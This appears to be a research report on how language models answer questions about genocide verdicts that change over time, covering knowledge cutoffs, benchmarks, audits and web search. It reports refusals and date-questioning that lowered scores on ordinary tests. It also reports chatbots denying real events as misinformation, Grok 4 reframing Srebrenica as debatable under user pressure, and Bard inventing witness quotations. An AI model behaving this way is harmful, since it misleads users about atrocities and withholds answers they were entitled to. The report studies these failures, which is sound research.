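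A more direct approach is to ask about dated events and see when the answers fail. For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025 that nobody could have answered before the event, such as the date of an actor's death. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 2, and the researchers used a statistical procedure to look for dates at which the average score dropped sharply. The table compares those dates with the cutoff each developer states and the one each model gave when asked.

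| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024 and January 2025 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023 and May 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

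Many models had two drops. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 until February 2023, then 0.93 until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the developer may have trained the model mainly on text up to early 2023 and added a more limited selection of later text. The model's knowledge of the news was therefore patchy for nearly two years before its stated cutoff. The United States recognised the Rohingya genocide in March 2022, before the first drop, and made its determination on Sudan in December 2023, during the patchy period.

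*FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) also treats the cutoff as gradual. It asks 200 multiple-choice questions about financial facts for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. It then fits a curve to a model's monthly accuracy, which starts high, declines and levels off low, and reports the months in which the decline begins and ends. A model can therefore answer some questions about a given month and fail on others, so a single correct answer about 2025 is little evidence that the model knows about the rest of that year.

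All these measurements concern well-covered subjects. The news questions come from eleven British and American outlets, and the financial questions cover the Chinese and American markets. Anthropic's *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models* describes model knowledge as solid on frequent topics but thin on "anything rare, recent, or niche". If these outlets cover a war much less than American politics, a model's effective cutoff for that war could easily be earlier than its cutoff for general news. Nobody seems to have measured the effective cutoff for Sudan, Myanmar or Tigray.

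### Older text outweighs the newer verdict

A verdict can be in the training data and still have little weight there, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose websites published 1,000 pages a month about the war in Sudan, and a developer collected text until the end of March 2025. The 21 months from April 2023 to December 2024 produced 21,000 pages, all from before the American determination. The next three months produced 3,000 more, but the developer collected only 40% of them because crawlers had not yet reached the rest. That leaves 1,200 later pages out of 22,200, or about 5%.

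More generally, if the developer collected a fraction c of the pages from m months after the determination, the later share is

c × m / (21 + c × m)

Even with every page collected, text written after the determination would not make up half of the total until the end of September 2026, 21 months later. Waiting a year after a verdict before collecting text reduces the imbalance but does not remove it.

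The example leaves out several factors that would favour the newer verdict. News organisations write far more on the day of a major announcement than on an ordinary day. If January 2025 had produced 5,000 pages instead of 1,000, the later share would rise to about 12%. Most of the 21,000 older pages are also about battles, hunger or refugees, not American determinations. The relevant comparison is between pages that report the December 2023 conclusion of war crimes and ethnic cleansing and pages that report the genocide determination, and the newer pages' share of these may be much higher than 5%. A question that names the determination and its date also resembles the newer pages more than the older ones.

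Developers often finish training on a smaller set of carefully chosen text, which can have a large effect for its size. In OLMo 2, a model with public training data, Van Adrichem and colleagues observed that the second stage shifted the model's implied current year from 2021 to 2023 in the smaller version and from 2022 to 2024 in the larger. On the other hand, the example ignores repeated copies of old articles, which would push the later share down. The 5% is therefore not the probability that the model will give the right answer.

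The best test of verdicts that changed before the cutoff comes from medicine. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) uses 16,501 questions built from systematic reviews, which weigh all the studies on a medical question and reach a conclusion that a later review may reverse. The answers to 512 of these questions had changed over time. All eight models tested had memorised outdated conclusions, and the average scores of five of them fell as the questions became more recent. The paper also traces outdated answers back to the training data.

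Medical reviews are a reasonable parallel to genocide verdicts, because in both cases an authoritative body replaces an earlier conclusion on a question people have discussed for years. But a new medical review seldom makes the news, while a determination by the US Secretary of State does. The medical results may therefore overstate the problem for famous verdicts, and are probably a closer guide to obscure ones, such as the findings of the UN commission on Ethiopia.

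### The model has learned both verdicts

A model sometimes gives an older answer even when the newer one is in its weights. Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Set the Clock* with 20,148 questions from Wikipedia tables, each with at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. They compared each model answer with the correct answer for every year. Meta's Llama 2, which has a cutoff of September 2022, best matched the correct answers for 2019.

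The researchers scored answers by word overlap on a scale of 0 to 100. Against the correct answers for 2022, Llama 2 scored 17.2. When they added the words "as of year 2022, the answer is" to each question and showed the model five examples of other questions with their 2022 answers, the score rose to 27.4. The added text contained none of the tested answers, so the model must already have learned many of them. After further training on 2022 answers to other questions, the model scored 27.9 even when the question did not mention a year.

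When the researchers accepted an answer that was correct for any year from 2000 to 2023, Llama 2 scored 55.9 before any adjustment. Accepting answers from any of 24 years inflates the score, but the result still suggests that many of the model's wrong answers were outdated rather than made up.

The questions in *Set the Clock* are about facts that change almost every year, while a genocide verdict may change once in a decade. Before a determination, most texts don't mention one at all, rather than stating that none has been made. So the improvement will not be the same size for genocide verdicts. The experiment still makes it worth trying a question such as "What is the US government's position on genocide in Sudan as of December 2026?", because naming the year takes only a few words and may produce a newer answer.

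Giving a model the date only partly works. Van Adrichem and colleagues put a year in the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the user's question. After training on such prompts, a small version of OLMo 2 gave the correct year in 94.6% of 351 cases, but its verb tenses matched that year in only 1.7%. A much larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, always gave the correct year and used matching tenses in 53.3% of cases. A model can therefore give the date correctly as December 2026 and still write as if it were an earlier year. The study did not test whether the date also changes which of two verdicts a model gives, so it is only plausible that the same problem affects answers about genocide.

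A date in the system prompt can also have unwanted effects. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) examined Meta's small Llama models, whose standard prompt states a knowledge cutoff of December 2023 just above today's date. Some dates lowered the models' scores on ordinary tests by ten percentage points or more. In those cases, between 11% and 52% of the answers contained a refusal or questioned the date. Four other model families also put the two dates side by side, but their scores showed no statistically significant drop, so Meta's training is probably part of the cause.

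Asking the model for its cutoff does not solve the problem either. GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, two years earlier than the drop that Pęzik and colleagues measured and almost three years earlier than OpenAI's date. A model that treats 2021 as its cutoff may leave out information about 2022 that was in its training data. Pęzik and colleagues also note that a developer can train a model to refuse questions about events after a declared cutoff, even when its training data covers those events.

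Models also make the opposite mistake and give a newer answer to a question about the past. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) gives the example of a model asked when, as of 2019, the Tokyo Olympics were due to be held. The plan was still 2020, but the model may answer 2021, the year they were later moved to. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) reports that accuracy collapsed on questions about the recommendation in an earlier year's medical guideline rather than the latest one. A model that correctly reports the American determination on the RSF might therefore wrongly state that the United States already held that view in mid-2024.

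Texts about genocide also disagree for reasons unrelated to time. Myanmar's government denied genocide, while UN investigators gave reasons to prosecute it. The New Lines Institute found genocide in Tigray, but the US government announced no such conclusion. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), a model trained on conflicting sources learns the conflicting versions, and chance can determine which one appears in an answer. If so, a user could ask the same question twice and get different verdicts, and one correct answer would not show that the model reliably gives the current verdict.

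### Denials of real events

Models sometimes deny events they have no data about, although the lack of data does not force them to. On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Shortly before 9 a.m. in New York, *Wired* journalists asked several chatbots why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured him. They used the free default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and also asked Perplexity, a search service that advertises "real-time answers". Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes the journalists' account.

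ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen," and said the United States had not invaded Venezuela. According to the AI critic Gary Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, it blamed the "confusion" on things such as sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Perplexity also rejected the premise and suggested that such claims probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios.

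Claude and Gemini did better than ChatGPT. Wired's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees* reports that Claude first answered that the events had not happened "as of my knowledge cutoff in January 2025". It then searched, found ten news sources and summarised the morning's events. ChatGPT and Claude both lacked the event in their stored knowledge, but of the two, only Claude said when its knowledge ended.

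CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) notes that the model behind ChatGPT had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024. Two days after the capture, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question, and it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so CJR blames the system's failure to search and argues that calling the denial "expected behavior" excuses the companies too easily. That criticism is fair for a product that offers search. The incident also shows how a model without search may answer when a user mentions an event missing from its training data.

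If a model answered similarly about Myanmar, the user would read that a real judgment of the world's highest court is a rumour. The answer could be especially persuasive because governments accused of genocide do spread false claims, and a warning about misinformation sounds sensible. This is an inference from the Venezuelan case, and nobody seems to have published a test of this kind on the ICJ's ruling.

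Models differ in how often they decline to answer when they lack the information. In *LLMLagBench*, on questions about events after the last drop in each model's scores, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95%, but GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32% and the small Gemma 3 4B only 13%. These rates may be higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers instructed the models to write "I don't know" if they did not know the answer.

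Models can also give outdated advice without denying anything. Pęzik and colleagues indirectly asked Llama 3.1 whether manufacturing workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed intervention. The European Union had adopted that level as its limit in February 2024, after the model's stated cutoff. The model's answer relied on older, less protective American standards and did not mention that its information might be out of date.

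### What to expect at three cutoffs

The grid below shows the expected answer from a model without search in December 2026, given only its cutoff. These answers are inferred from the dates of the verdicts, not from test results. "Current" means that the expected answer matches the position at that date.

| Question | Correct answer in December 2026 | Cutoff June 2024 | Cutoff June 2025 | Cutoff October 2026 |
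|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the US government determined that the RSF committed genocide? | Yes, since January 2025 | Stale | Current, unless older text outweighs it | Current |
| Has the ICJ ruled that Myanmar committed genocide? | Yes, since November 2026 | Stale | Stale | Stale |
| Has the US government determined that genocide occurred in Tigray? | No | Current | Current | Current |

The answer is hardest to predict in the cell for the RSF and a June 2025 cutoff. The model's training data covers the determination and about five months of later text, so it could answer correctly or repeat the 2023 conclusion. The Tigray row works as a control. A model with any of the three cutoffs should answer "no", which is correct only because the United States has not changed its position. If a model answers "yes", a missing update cannot be the reason.

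Calling an answer "stale" also covers up differences that matter to the reader. These invented answers, all from a model with a cutoff of October 2026, show four types:

- A stale verdict: "The ICJ has not yet ruled on whether Myanmar committed genocide."
- A correctly dated old statement: "As of October 2026, the ICJ had held hearings but had not yet ruled."
- A flat denial: "The ICJ has not ruled that Myanmar committed genocide, and reports that it has are false."
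- An invented determination: "In 2023 the United States determined that genocide occurred in Tigray."

The dated statement stays true however the law develops, but it does not give the user the ruling. The stale verdict presents the same old information as current. The flat denial also contradicts correct information that the user may already have. The invented determination was never true, so newer training data might not prevent it.

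Users cannot tell these errors apart by how confident an answer sounds. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, tested six models on 3,511 questions about who held a post or owned a company. They separated stale recall, where the model named someone who had once held the post, from confabulation, where it named someone who never had. Standard measures of a model's uncertainty did little better than chance at detecting facts that had changed since training. The researchers could tell stale recall from confabulation quite well, but only by examining numbers inside the model that chatbot users cannot see.

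A guess can also be right. If a model with a cutoff of October 2026 answers in December that the ICJ found Myanmar responsible for genocide, the answer is correct, but nothing in the model's training data supports it. Asking for the date of the judgment and the judges' vote would expose most such guesses.

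## What have tests of language models on genocide questions found?

Nobody seems to have published a study that compares model answers before and after a genocide verdict on Sudan, the Rohingya, Tigray or Gaza. Researchers have instead tested models on atrocities that historians and courts judged long ago, and on invented conflicts between real countries. The models were mostly right about the best-known genocides and made more mistakes about less documented ones. Their answers also changed with the language of the question, the countries named and the pressure a user applied. These tests are only indirect evidence of how models handle changing verdicts, because the correct answers did not change during the tests.

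### Atrocities with settled verdicts

In *From prosthetic memory to prosthetic denial*, Ulloa, Zucker and colleagues (2025) tested whether models repeat atrocity deniers' claims about the Holodomor (the famine of 1932–33 in Soviet Ukraine), the Holocaust, the mass killings under the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia, and the 1994 genocide against the Tutsi in Rwanda. For each case, experts wrote nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether the Nazis invented the Holodomor to stir up anti-Communist feeling.

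The researchers put the questions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Mixtral 8x22B and Gemini 1.5 Pro in November 2024, in English and in one other language linked to the case. Each model had to answer yes or no and give a reason. An answer counted as wrong if its yes or no differed from the experts'. Of 370 answers, 37 (10%) were wrong.

| Case | Second language | Wrong answers | Share |
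|---|---|---|---|
| Holodomor | Ukrainian | 2 of 90 | 2% |
| Holocaust | German | 5 of 90 | 6% |
| Rwanda | French | 10 of 90 | 11% |
| Cambodia | Khmer | 20 of 100 | 20% |

The overall score slightly overstates the models' performance. The experts expected "no" for 27 of the 36 questions, so a model that always answered "no" would have been right three-quarters of the time.

Of the 20 wrong answers on Cambodia, 18 were in Khmer. Some blamed Vietnam for the genocide, and others portrayed the Khmer Rouge leaders as patriots. Part of the problem was that Mixtral could not handle the Khmer prompts and left answers blank or wrote things like "Angkor Wat". Ukrainian, like Khmer, makes up well under 1% of web content, but the models did about as well in Ukrainian as in English.

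Most of the errors on Rwanda came from a question about the exact outcome of Théoneste Bagosora's trial. Many regard him as the mastermind of the genocide. The international tribunal for Rwanda convicted him of genocide and crimes against humanity, but not of conspiracy to commit genocide. Only GPT-4o in English and Claude in French correctly answered that he was not convicted of conspiracy. Questions about Sudan or Myanmar need the same precision about who made which decision.

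Claude's Khmer answer about Cambodia said the term "genocide" was not entirely correct, on the grounds that the Khmer Rouge did not mean to kill a specific ethnic group. This was wrong about the ethnic Vietnamese and the Cham, a minority in Cambodia, because the Khmer Rouge Tribunal found genocide against both groups. But most of the victims were ethnic Khmer, and the tribunal did not treat their deaths as genocide, so the answer was roughly right about them as a matter of law.

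The answer key gives "no" as the correct answer to whether the Khmer Rouge committed genocide against the Vietnamese, which contradicts the paper's own account of the tribunal. Only two English answers on Cambodia counted as wrong, so either nearly every model denied that genocide in English, or the printed key contains a mistake, which seems more likely.

The answer key also counts the lack of a verdict as a "no". One question asked whether Tutsis committed genocide against Hutus in eastern Zaire in 1996 and 1997. Most answers noted that no international authority had declared this a genocide, or that the violence had not met the legal criteria. Llama's French answer called the question "still debated". Ulloa and colleagues accept that Llama's answers were not inaccurate. A test on Tigray would have the same problem unless it had separate questions on whether genocide occurred and whether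 a particular government had said so.

Models did much worse in an audit with harder questions and older chatbots. *High-Risk Memories?* (Makhortykh, Vziatysheva and Sydorova, 2026) tested ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Google Bard on Second World War atrocities in Ukraine against Jews, Poles and Ukrainians. The researchers wrote 74 prompts and gave each one to every chatbot once in English, once in Ukrainian and once in Russian, for a total of 666 responses. Two people compared the responses with answers based on the work of Western and Ukrainian experts.

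The best combination of chatbot and language was fully accurate only about half the time. Bard in Russian and Bing Chat in Ukrainian scored around 30% or less. For general questions about the Holocaust, Bard and ChatGPT reached about 70% in English, but accuracy fell for lesser-known massacres. ChatGPT gave no fully correct answers in Ukrainian about atrocities against Ukrainians. Bard added false details in response to more than half of the prompts, sometimes including quotations from nonexistent witnesses.

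The researchers collected these answers in September 2023, so the percentages are weak evidence of how current products perform. Many of the questions asked for the number of victims or the identity of the perpetrators, which made them harder to get right by luck than yes-or-no questions. For example, ChatGPT answered that 30,000 to 60,000 Jews were killed at Babyn Yar in September 1941. The established figure is around 33,000, so the coders marked the answer partly correct.

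Makhortykh and colleagues also counted moral statements, such as calling an atrocity a "dark chapter". Bard included them in over 80% of its English answers about specific atrocities against Poles, but about a quarter as often when the same questions were in Russian. A user could easily mistake such differences in tone for differences in how serious the crimes were.

Both audits found more errors about less documented events. This is a reason to expect more errors about Tigray than about the Holocaust, although neither audit included a war from this century.

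### Conflicts with the roles reversed

A model may state the law correctly and still apply it unevenly. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on pairs of scenarios that were identical except that the attacker and victim were swapped. In one pair, Russian forces bomb an apartment building and kill 106 Ukrainian civilians in the first version, and Ukrainian forces do the same to Russian civilians in the second. An even-handed model should give the same analysis of both.

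The researchers wrote 61 scenarios, six of them about genocide, and set them in 2028 so they could not match real events. For each scenario, a model had to classify the crime, defend the attacker, argue the victim's case or rate the severity from 1 to 10. The seven models came from American, European and Chinese developers, and all were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. Together the models answered 5,600 pairs, all in English.

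A separate model, Claude Opus 4.5, compared the two answers in each pair. It scored their differences from 0 to 3 in each of five categories: wording, severity, depth of argument, legal standards and attribution of responsibility. The total for a pair could range from 0 (equal treatment) to 15.

For countries in conflict or tension with each other, the average score ranged from 2.87 for GPT-OSS-120B to 4.96 for Qwen3.5-122B. Every model scored lower on pairs of invented countries and on pairs such as France and Germany. The gap between the two groups ranged from 0.50 to 2.11 points.

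Much of the raw score is unrelated to the countries. When Abboud and colleagues reworded only the opening line of a prompt and kept the roles the same, the two answers differed by 2.54 points on average. Swapping the countries added another 1.24 points.

In one pair, Mistral-Small-3.2 had to classify the abduction of about 3,500 children under 15, whom an army had forced to fight. When Azerbaijan was the attacker and the children were Armenian, the answer included a section on genocide, which it said could apply if the abuse was part of an effort to destroy the group. The answer did not mention genocide when Armenia was the attacker.

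The model raised the possibility of genocide for one set of victims but not for the other. Leaving it out of both answers would have been defensible, because the researchers had written the scenario as a war crime. The example is more uneven than most because the researchers used a fixed rule to select it, taking the pair closest to the 90th percentile among those in which the model accepted the task and the facts.

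None of the 32 country pairs includes Sudan or Myanmar. Ethiopia and Eritrea had the lowest average score of the pairs in conflict or tension, at 2.89, but the two countries fought on the same side in Tigray. Israel and Palestine scored 4.85, among the highest. Whether the models treated Israel or Palestine better depended on how the researchers measured it.

One part of the experiment is relevant to stored knowledge. When Abboud and colleagues moved the scenarios from 2028 to 2023, a year the training data covers, the average score rose by 1.19 points for Qwen3.5-397B and 0.68 for MiniMax-M2.7. Most of the other models showed no clear change. The increase coincided with more cases in which a model disputed the facts in one version but accepted them in the other. Telling the models to accept the stated facts lowered the scores of MiniMax-M2.7 and both Qwen models.

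ChatGPT also disputed the facts when it denied that US forces had captured Maduro, but the 2023 scenarios were invented, so there was good reason to dispute them.

### Pressure, wording, language and location

A model can also stop presenting a genocide verdict as settled because a user asks it to. In an example from *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?* (2026), a user asked xAI's Grok 4 to revise a summary about Srebrenica by removing the genocide framing from the opening and presenting the matter as a question scholars still debate. Grok 4 complied, putting "Scholarly Debates" in the title and using the word "genocide" only in a later section, as one perspective among others.

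The ICJ had ruled in 2007 that the killings at Srebrenica were genocide, so the model's cutoff cannot explain the change. But the revised summary reads much like an outdated answer, and a researcher who saw only the final text could easily blame old training data for a change the user had requested. According to *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?*, this kind of user pressure was the main trigger of failures in all the models tested.

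Much smaller changes in wording can matter too. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026) measured how often an added phrase changed the label models gave to a conflict event. For events in Cameroon, adding "violating human rights" changed the label in 66.7% of cases, compared with baseline noise of 12.2%. Some of these changes are reasonable, since the phrase is itself a claim about what happened. But they also mean that the same model may answer a question about "atrocities" in Darfur differently from one about "clashes" there.

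A model's answer can change with the language of the question, even when the question's meaning stays the same. Euronews (2026) describes research by Policy Genome, which put seven questions based on Russian disinformation to Claude, DeepSeek, ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and the Russian chatbot Alice. One asked whether the Bucha massacre in Ukraine was staged, a false claim that the Kremlin has spread. How likely an answer was to contain disinformation or propaganda depended on the language of the question. Seven questions are too few to show how large the effect would be on other subjects.

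Hibrid.info, a fact-checking site, ran a broader test in 2025. *When chatbots become 'answer engines'* (Mehmeti, 2026) describes how a research team gave 100 prompts to ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Alice. The prompts covered Kosovo's independence, the legacy of war in the Western Balkans and disputed territories elsewhere, such as Crimea. The team entered each prompt in a new chat, fact-checked the answers and assessed how similar they were in meaning.

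In the study led by Mehmeti, most answers were broadly accurate. ChatGPT and DeepSeek did best and often gave similarly worded answers, while Alice refused or evaded questions most often. The study does not include accuracy percentages, so its results cannot be compared with those of the other audits.

The team also asked three sensitive questions, in English, from six Balkan countries. ChatGPT and DeepSeek gave fairly stable answers across countries. Alice answered in Russian in some countries and refused in others, and it sometimes mixed languages within one answer. Two people in different countries can therefore get different answers to the same question on the same day, for reasons unrelated to a knowledge cutoff.

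### Refusals and omissions

An answer can avoid a genocide verdict without contradicting it. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) examined 156,486 answers from 14 models to the request "Tell me about" followed by the name of a political figure. The requests covered 2,371 people in up to six languages. About 3.3% of the answers were refusals. The Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen refused more often when asked about people born in China than about people from other regions.

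The researchers also looked for omissions. They expected every model to mention a particular crime, such as genocide or war crimes, if at least 80% of the models that described the person mentioned it. In the group born in "other developed countries", 310 people met that condition for at least one crime. GPT-4o left out such a crime for 9% of them. Noels and colleagues call the results "not clear cut", partly because the samples were small. Models that wrote shorter answers also tended to leave more out.

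This method would miss most outdated verdicts. Suppose only three of the 14 models had training data from after a new determination. The other 11 would leave it out, but the method would record no omission, because it does so only when most models mention the determination.

Some refusals come from the website rather than the model. Pacheco, Cavalini and Comarela (2025), in *Echoes of Power*, asked ChatGPT and DeepSeek 50 geopolitical questions through their public websites. DeepSeek refused six, including one on whether Taiwan belongs to China. In some cases the site began to show the model's answer and then replaced it with a standard message suggesting another topic.

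### Why settled cases cannot isolate a cutoff

Isolating the effect of a knowledge cutoff requires comparing models whose training ended before a verdict with models whose training ended after it. The audits of historical cases with settled verdicts cannot make this comparison, because every model tested finished training long after the main verdicts it was asked about. A wrong answer about Cambodia may come from thin coverage, a weak grasp of Khmer or the wording of the question, but not from a cutoff that came before the verdict.

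Repeating a test later with the same models does not solve this. Ulloa and colleagues did so in March 2025, and 96.2% of the yes-or-no answers were the same. Even if they had asked about the American determination on the RSF, which came between the two runs, the answers would have shown nothing about cutoffs.

The audits are still useful as a baseline. In the second run, 14 of 370 answers changed even though the questions were the same, so a difference of a few percentage points between an older and a newer model could easily be due to chance.

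Developers also change their products for reasons unrelated to new facts. Ulloa and colleagues mention that in May 2025 Grok produced output casting doubt on whether six million Jews died in the Holocaust. No new evidence had appeared, so a researcher comparing Grok's answers before and after that month could have mistaken a product fault for an effect of training data.

### A test that would fill the gap

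The missing study would ask the same dated questions of models with cutoffs before and after a determination, with search on and off. The 7 January 2025 determination on the RSF is the best place to start because models with suitable cutoffs already exist, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 (before the determination) and GPT-5.4 (after it). Comparing models from one developer removes some, but not all, of the other differences between them. The researchers should also measure each model's effective cutoff for news about Sudan.

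Four questions would be enough for a small version.

| Had the US government determined that... | Correct answer | What the question checks |
|---|---|---|
| the RSF committed genocide, as of 1 December 2024? | No | Whether a newer model wrongly moves the determination back in time |
| the RSF committed genocide, as of 1 March 2025? | Yes | Whether the model gives the new determination |
| Myanmar's military committed genocide, as of 1 March 2025? | Yes, since March 2022 | Whether the newer model is simply better informed |
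| genocide occurred in Tigray, as of 1 March 2025? | No | Whether the newer model says "yes" to any question about genocide |

The Myanmar and Tigray questions are controls, because their answers did not change between the two cutoffs. Let R be the share of correct answers to the second question and C the share of correct answers to the two controls. With search off, the effect of having the determination in the training data is roughly

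effect = (R after − R before) − (C after − C before)

where "before" and "after" refer to the models' cutoffs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that R rises from 10% to 80% and C from 70% to 85%. The newer model improved by 70 points on the RSF question, but 15 of those points may reflect general improvement, which leaves an effect of 55 points.

A more expensive version would use a single open-weight model instead of comparing different models. Researchers could train two copies of it further on equal amounts of news, one on text up to December 2024 and the other on text up to March 2025. The copies would then differ in little except what they had read about those three months.

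Running every question both with and without search would distinguish two failures that look the same to a user. If the older model is wrong without search but right with it, its stored knowledge lacked the determination and search supplied it. If the newer model is wrong without search, the determination may have been in its training data but carried too little weight there.

Researchers need to ask each question many times. If the true share of correct answers is p and a researcher collects n independent answers, the standard error of the measured share is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. With p at 50%, 25 answers give a standard error of 10 percentage points, and 100 answers give 5. Researchers should also use several neutral wordings, because a single wording may produce unusual answers no matter how often it is repeated. Asking in Arabic as well as English would show whether people in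 Sudan get the same answers as people elsewhere.

The researchers should send the questions through the developers' programming interfaces, where they can keep the model version constant and avoid filters on a public website. They could test the public chatbots separately, from a fixed location.

In *Evaluating free AI chatbots on civic and human rights topics*, experts score neutrality, factuality, balance and tone separately. Factuality needs its own score because a calm, balanced answer can still report a superseded determination. Scorers should record the body, label and date given in each answer, without knowing which model wrote it.

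If another model scores the answers, it needs the answer key, because a model that finished training before a verdict could mark the correct answer as false. People should also check its scores. In *Poli-Bias*, agreement between two human annotators was 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but agreement between them and Claude was 0.50. Half of that sample was deliberately difficult pairs, and on the randomly chosen half Claude's agreement with the annotators was 0.69.

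So far, researchers can collect answers only from models whose training data predates the ICJ's ruling on Myanmar, because developers will need time to release models trained on text from after November 2026. Developers often withdraw older models, so researchers who want to compare answers from before and after the ruling will need to collect and store current models' answers now.

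## Does web search correct an old verdict?

Web search can correct an old verdict if the system searches, finds a page that reports the new verdict and bases its answer on it. When researchers gave models a single correct document, the models usually stopped giving a wrong stored answer. They did much worse when they were given an outdated document alongside the correct one. None of the tests described here covered genocide verdicts, so they are only indirect evidence for Sudan, the Rohingya and Tigray.

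### Five steps from question to answer

Most systems produce a retrieval-augmented answer in roughly these steps, though some repeat or merge them:

1. The system decides whether to search.
2. It writes a search query.
3. A search engine ranks the matching pages, and the system keeps the top few.
4. The model reads passages from those pages.
5. The model reconciles the passages with its stored knowledge and writes the answer.

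This example shows how an old verdict can persist through each step. On 26 November 2026, a week after the ICJ's ruling, a user asks a chatbot, "Did Myanmar commit genocide against the Rohingya?" The model's knowledge cutoff is June 2026, so in its stored knowledge the judges are still deliberating. The chatbot and its behaviour are invented, but the articles it might find are real.

For such a model, the chance of a current answer is roughly

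s × r × u

where s is the chance that the system searches, r is the chance that it then retrieves a page reporting the ruling, and u is the chance that the model relies on that page. With invented values of 90%, 95% and 90%, the result is 77%. Each step works well on its own, yet almost a quarter of the answers miss the ruling. A better model would raise u, but that does not help when the system never searches.

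### Deciding to search and writing the query

The user's question is unlikely to prompt a search because it is in the past tense and concerns events of 2017, about which the model has plenty of stored knowledge. A question such as "What did the ICJ decide last week?" would be much more likely to prompt one. If the system does not search, the user gets an outdated verdict even though the product could have looked up the ruling. CJR attributed ChatGPT's denial that US forces had captured Nicolás Maduro to the same failure to search.

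*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, reports a similar answer. Asked in Portuguese why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini called this a misconception and suggested that science fiction films or misinformation had confused the user. In fact, two astronauts had spent just over nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days. The answer cited no sources, so Gemini may not have searched the web.

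If the system does search, the model writes the query using information it already has. In the illustration, it might search for "ICJ Myanmar genocide hearings" and find reports from January 2026, or for "UN report Rohingya genocide" and find reports from 2018. The second query could lead to an answer that correctly describes the UN mission's conclusion and the American determination but leaves out the court. A model whose training data does not include the judgment is unlikely to search for it by name. But if the developer has put today's date in the system prompt, the model can add "November 2026" to its query even if its training data includes nothing about that month.

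### Ranking old pages alongside new ones

The best search results for this question answer it in the headline, as Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026) does. But search engines rank pages partly by how well their words match the query, and old pages can match just as well. A search for the ruling can still return CNN's *Myanmar genocide case can go ahead, top UN court rules* (2022). Its headline shares the words "Myanmar", "genocide", "top", "court" and "rules" with the headline of WGCU's report on the 2026 judgment. The CNN article covers the court's decision that it had jurisdiction and says the rest of the case will take years.

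*HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) measured how often outdated pages appear among search results. The researchers compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024 and picked out sentences in which a fact had changed. Language models then turned each change into a question with a current answer and an outdated one. This produced 96,124 questions, and the researchers used 10,000 in their tests. They also built a search engine that held both current and older versions of the articles.

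The table shows how often the top five results included a document with the current answer and how often they included one with the outdated answer. Both could appear for the same question.

| Ranking method | Current document in top five | Outdated document in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Word matching only | 87% | 88% |
| Word matching, with older documents marked down | 70% | 50% |

Ranking older documents lower removed many outdated ones from the top five results, but also some current ones. Another common remedy is a reranker, a second model that reorders the results by relevance. The reranker was good at judging what a passage was about but not whether it was still true. In one set-up, adding it raised the share of questions with a current passage in the top five from 70% to 73%, but also raised the share with an outdated passage from 53% to 56%.

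A search for the ICJ's ruling should work better than this, at least in the first weeks. News organisations around the world reported the judgment, and their articles differ greatly from older ones about the case. In *HoH*, the outdated documents were mostly earlier versions of the same article, which makes them unusually hard to tell apart. The ranking problem is probably more serious for verdicts that get little coverage, such as a future UN finding on Tigray.

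Old text can also look new. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* found that AI search tools cited syndicated and copied versions of news articles. If a website copied CNN's 2022 article this year and gave it a new date, a search engine that favours recent pages could rank the copy higher.

### Reading pages from different dates

Even a page from the right day may not clearly answer the question. HeadTopics' *UN World Court Delivers Landmark Genocide Ruling Against Myanmar* describes the judgment of 19 November, but on the verdict it reports only that the judges "assessed whether" the acts were genocide. It also gives the scheduled time for reading out the ruling. Its examples of recognised genocides are Rwanda, Srebrenica and Cambodia, not the Rohingya. A model that relied on this article could easily conclude that the outcome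 was still unknown.

A page can also be current on one point and outdated on another. WGCU's report gives the verdict correctly but notes that Myanmar's government had not yet responded. Myanmar rejected the judgment the next day, so a chatbot that relied on this report a week later would be wrong about the government's response.

Ouyang and colleagues also tested how models answer when they read current and outdated passages together. They gave each model three passages, one of which contained the current answer. In one version of the test, the other two were on a similar subject but did not contain an answer. In another, an outdated passage replaced one of those two. Where the correct and wrong answers in the table add up to less than 100%, the remaining responses mostly expressed uncertainty.

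| Model | Correct, no outdated passage | Wrong, no outdated passage | Correct, one outdated passage | Wrong, one outdated passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93% | 4% | 81% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 5% | 67% | 19% |
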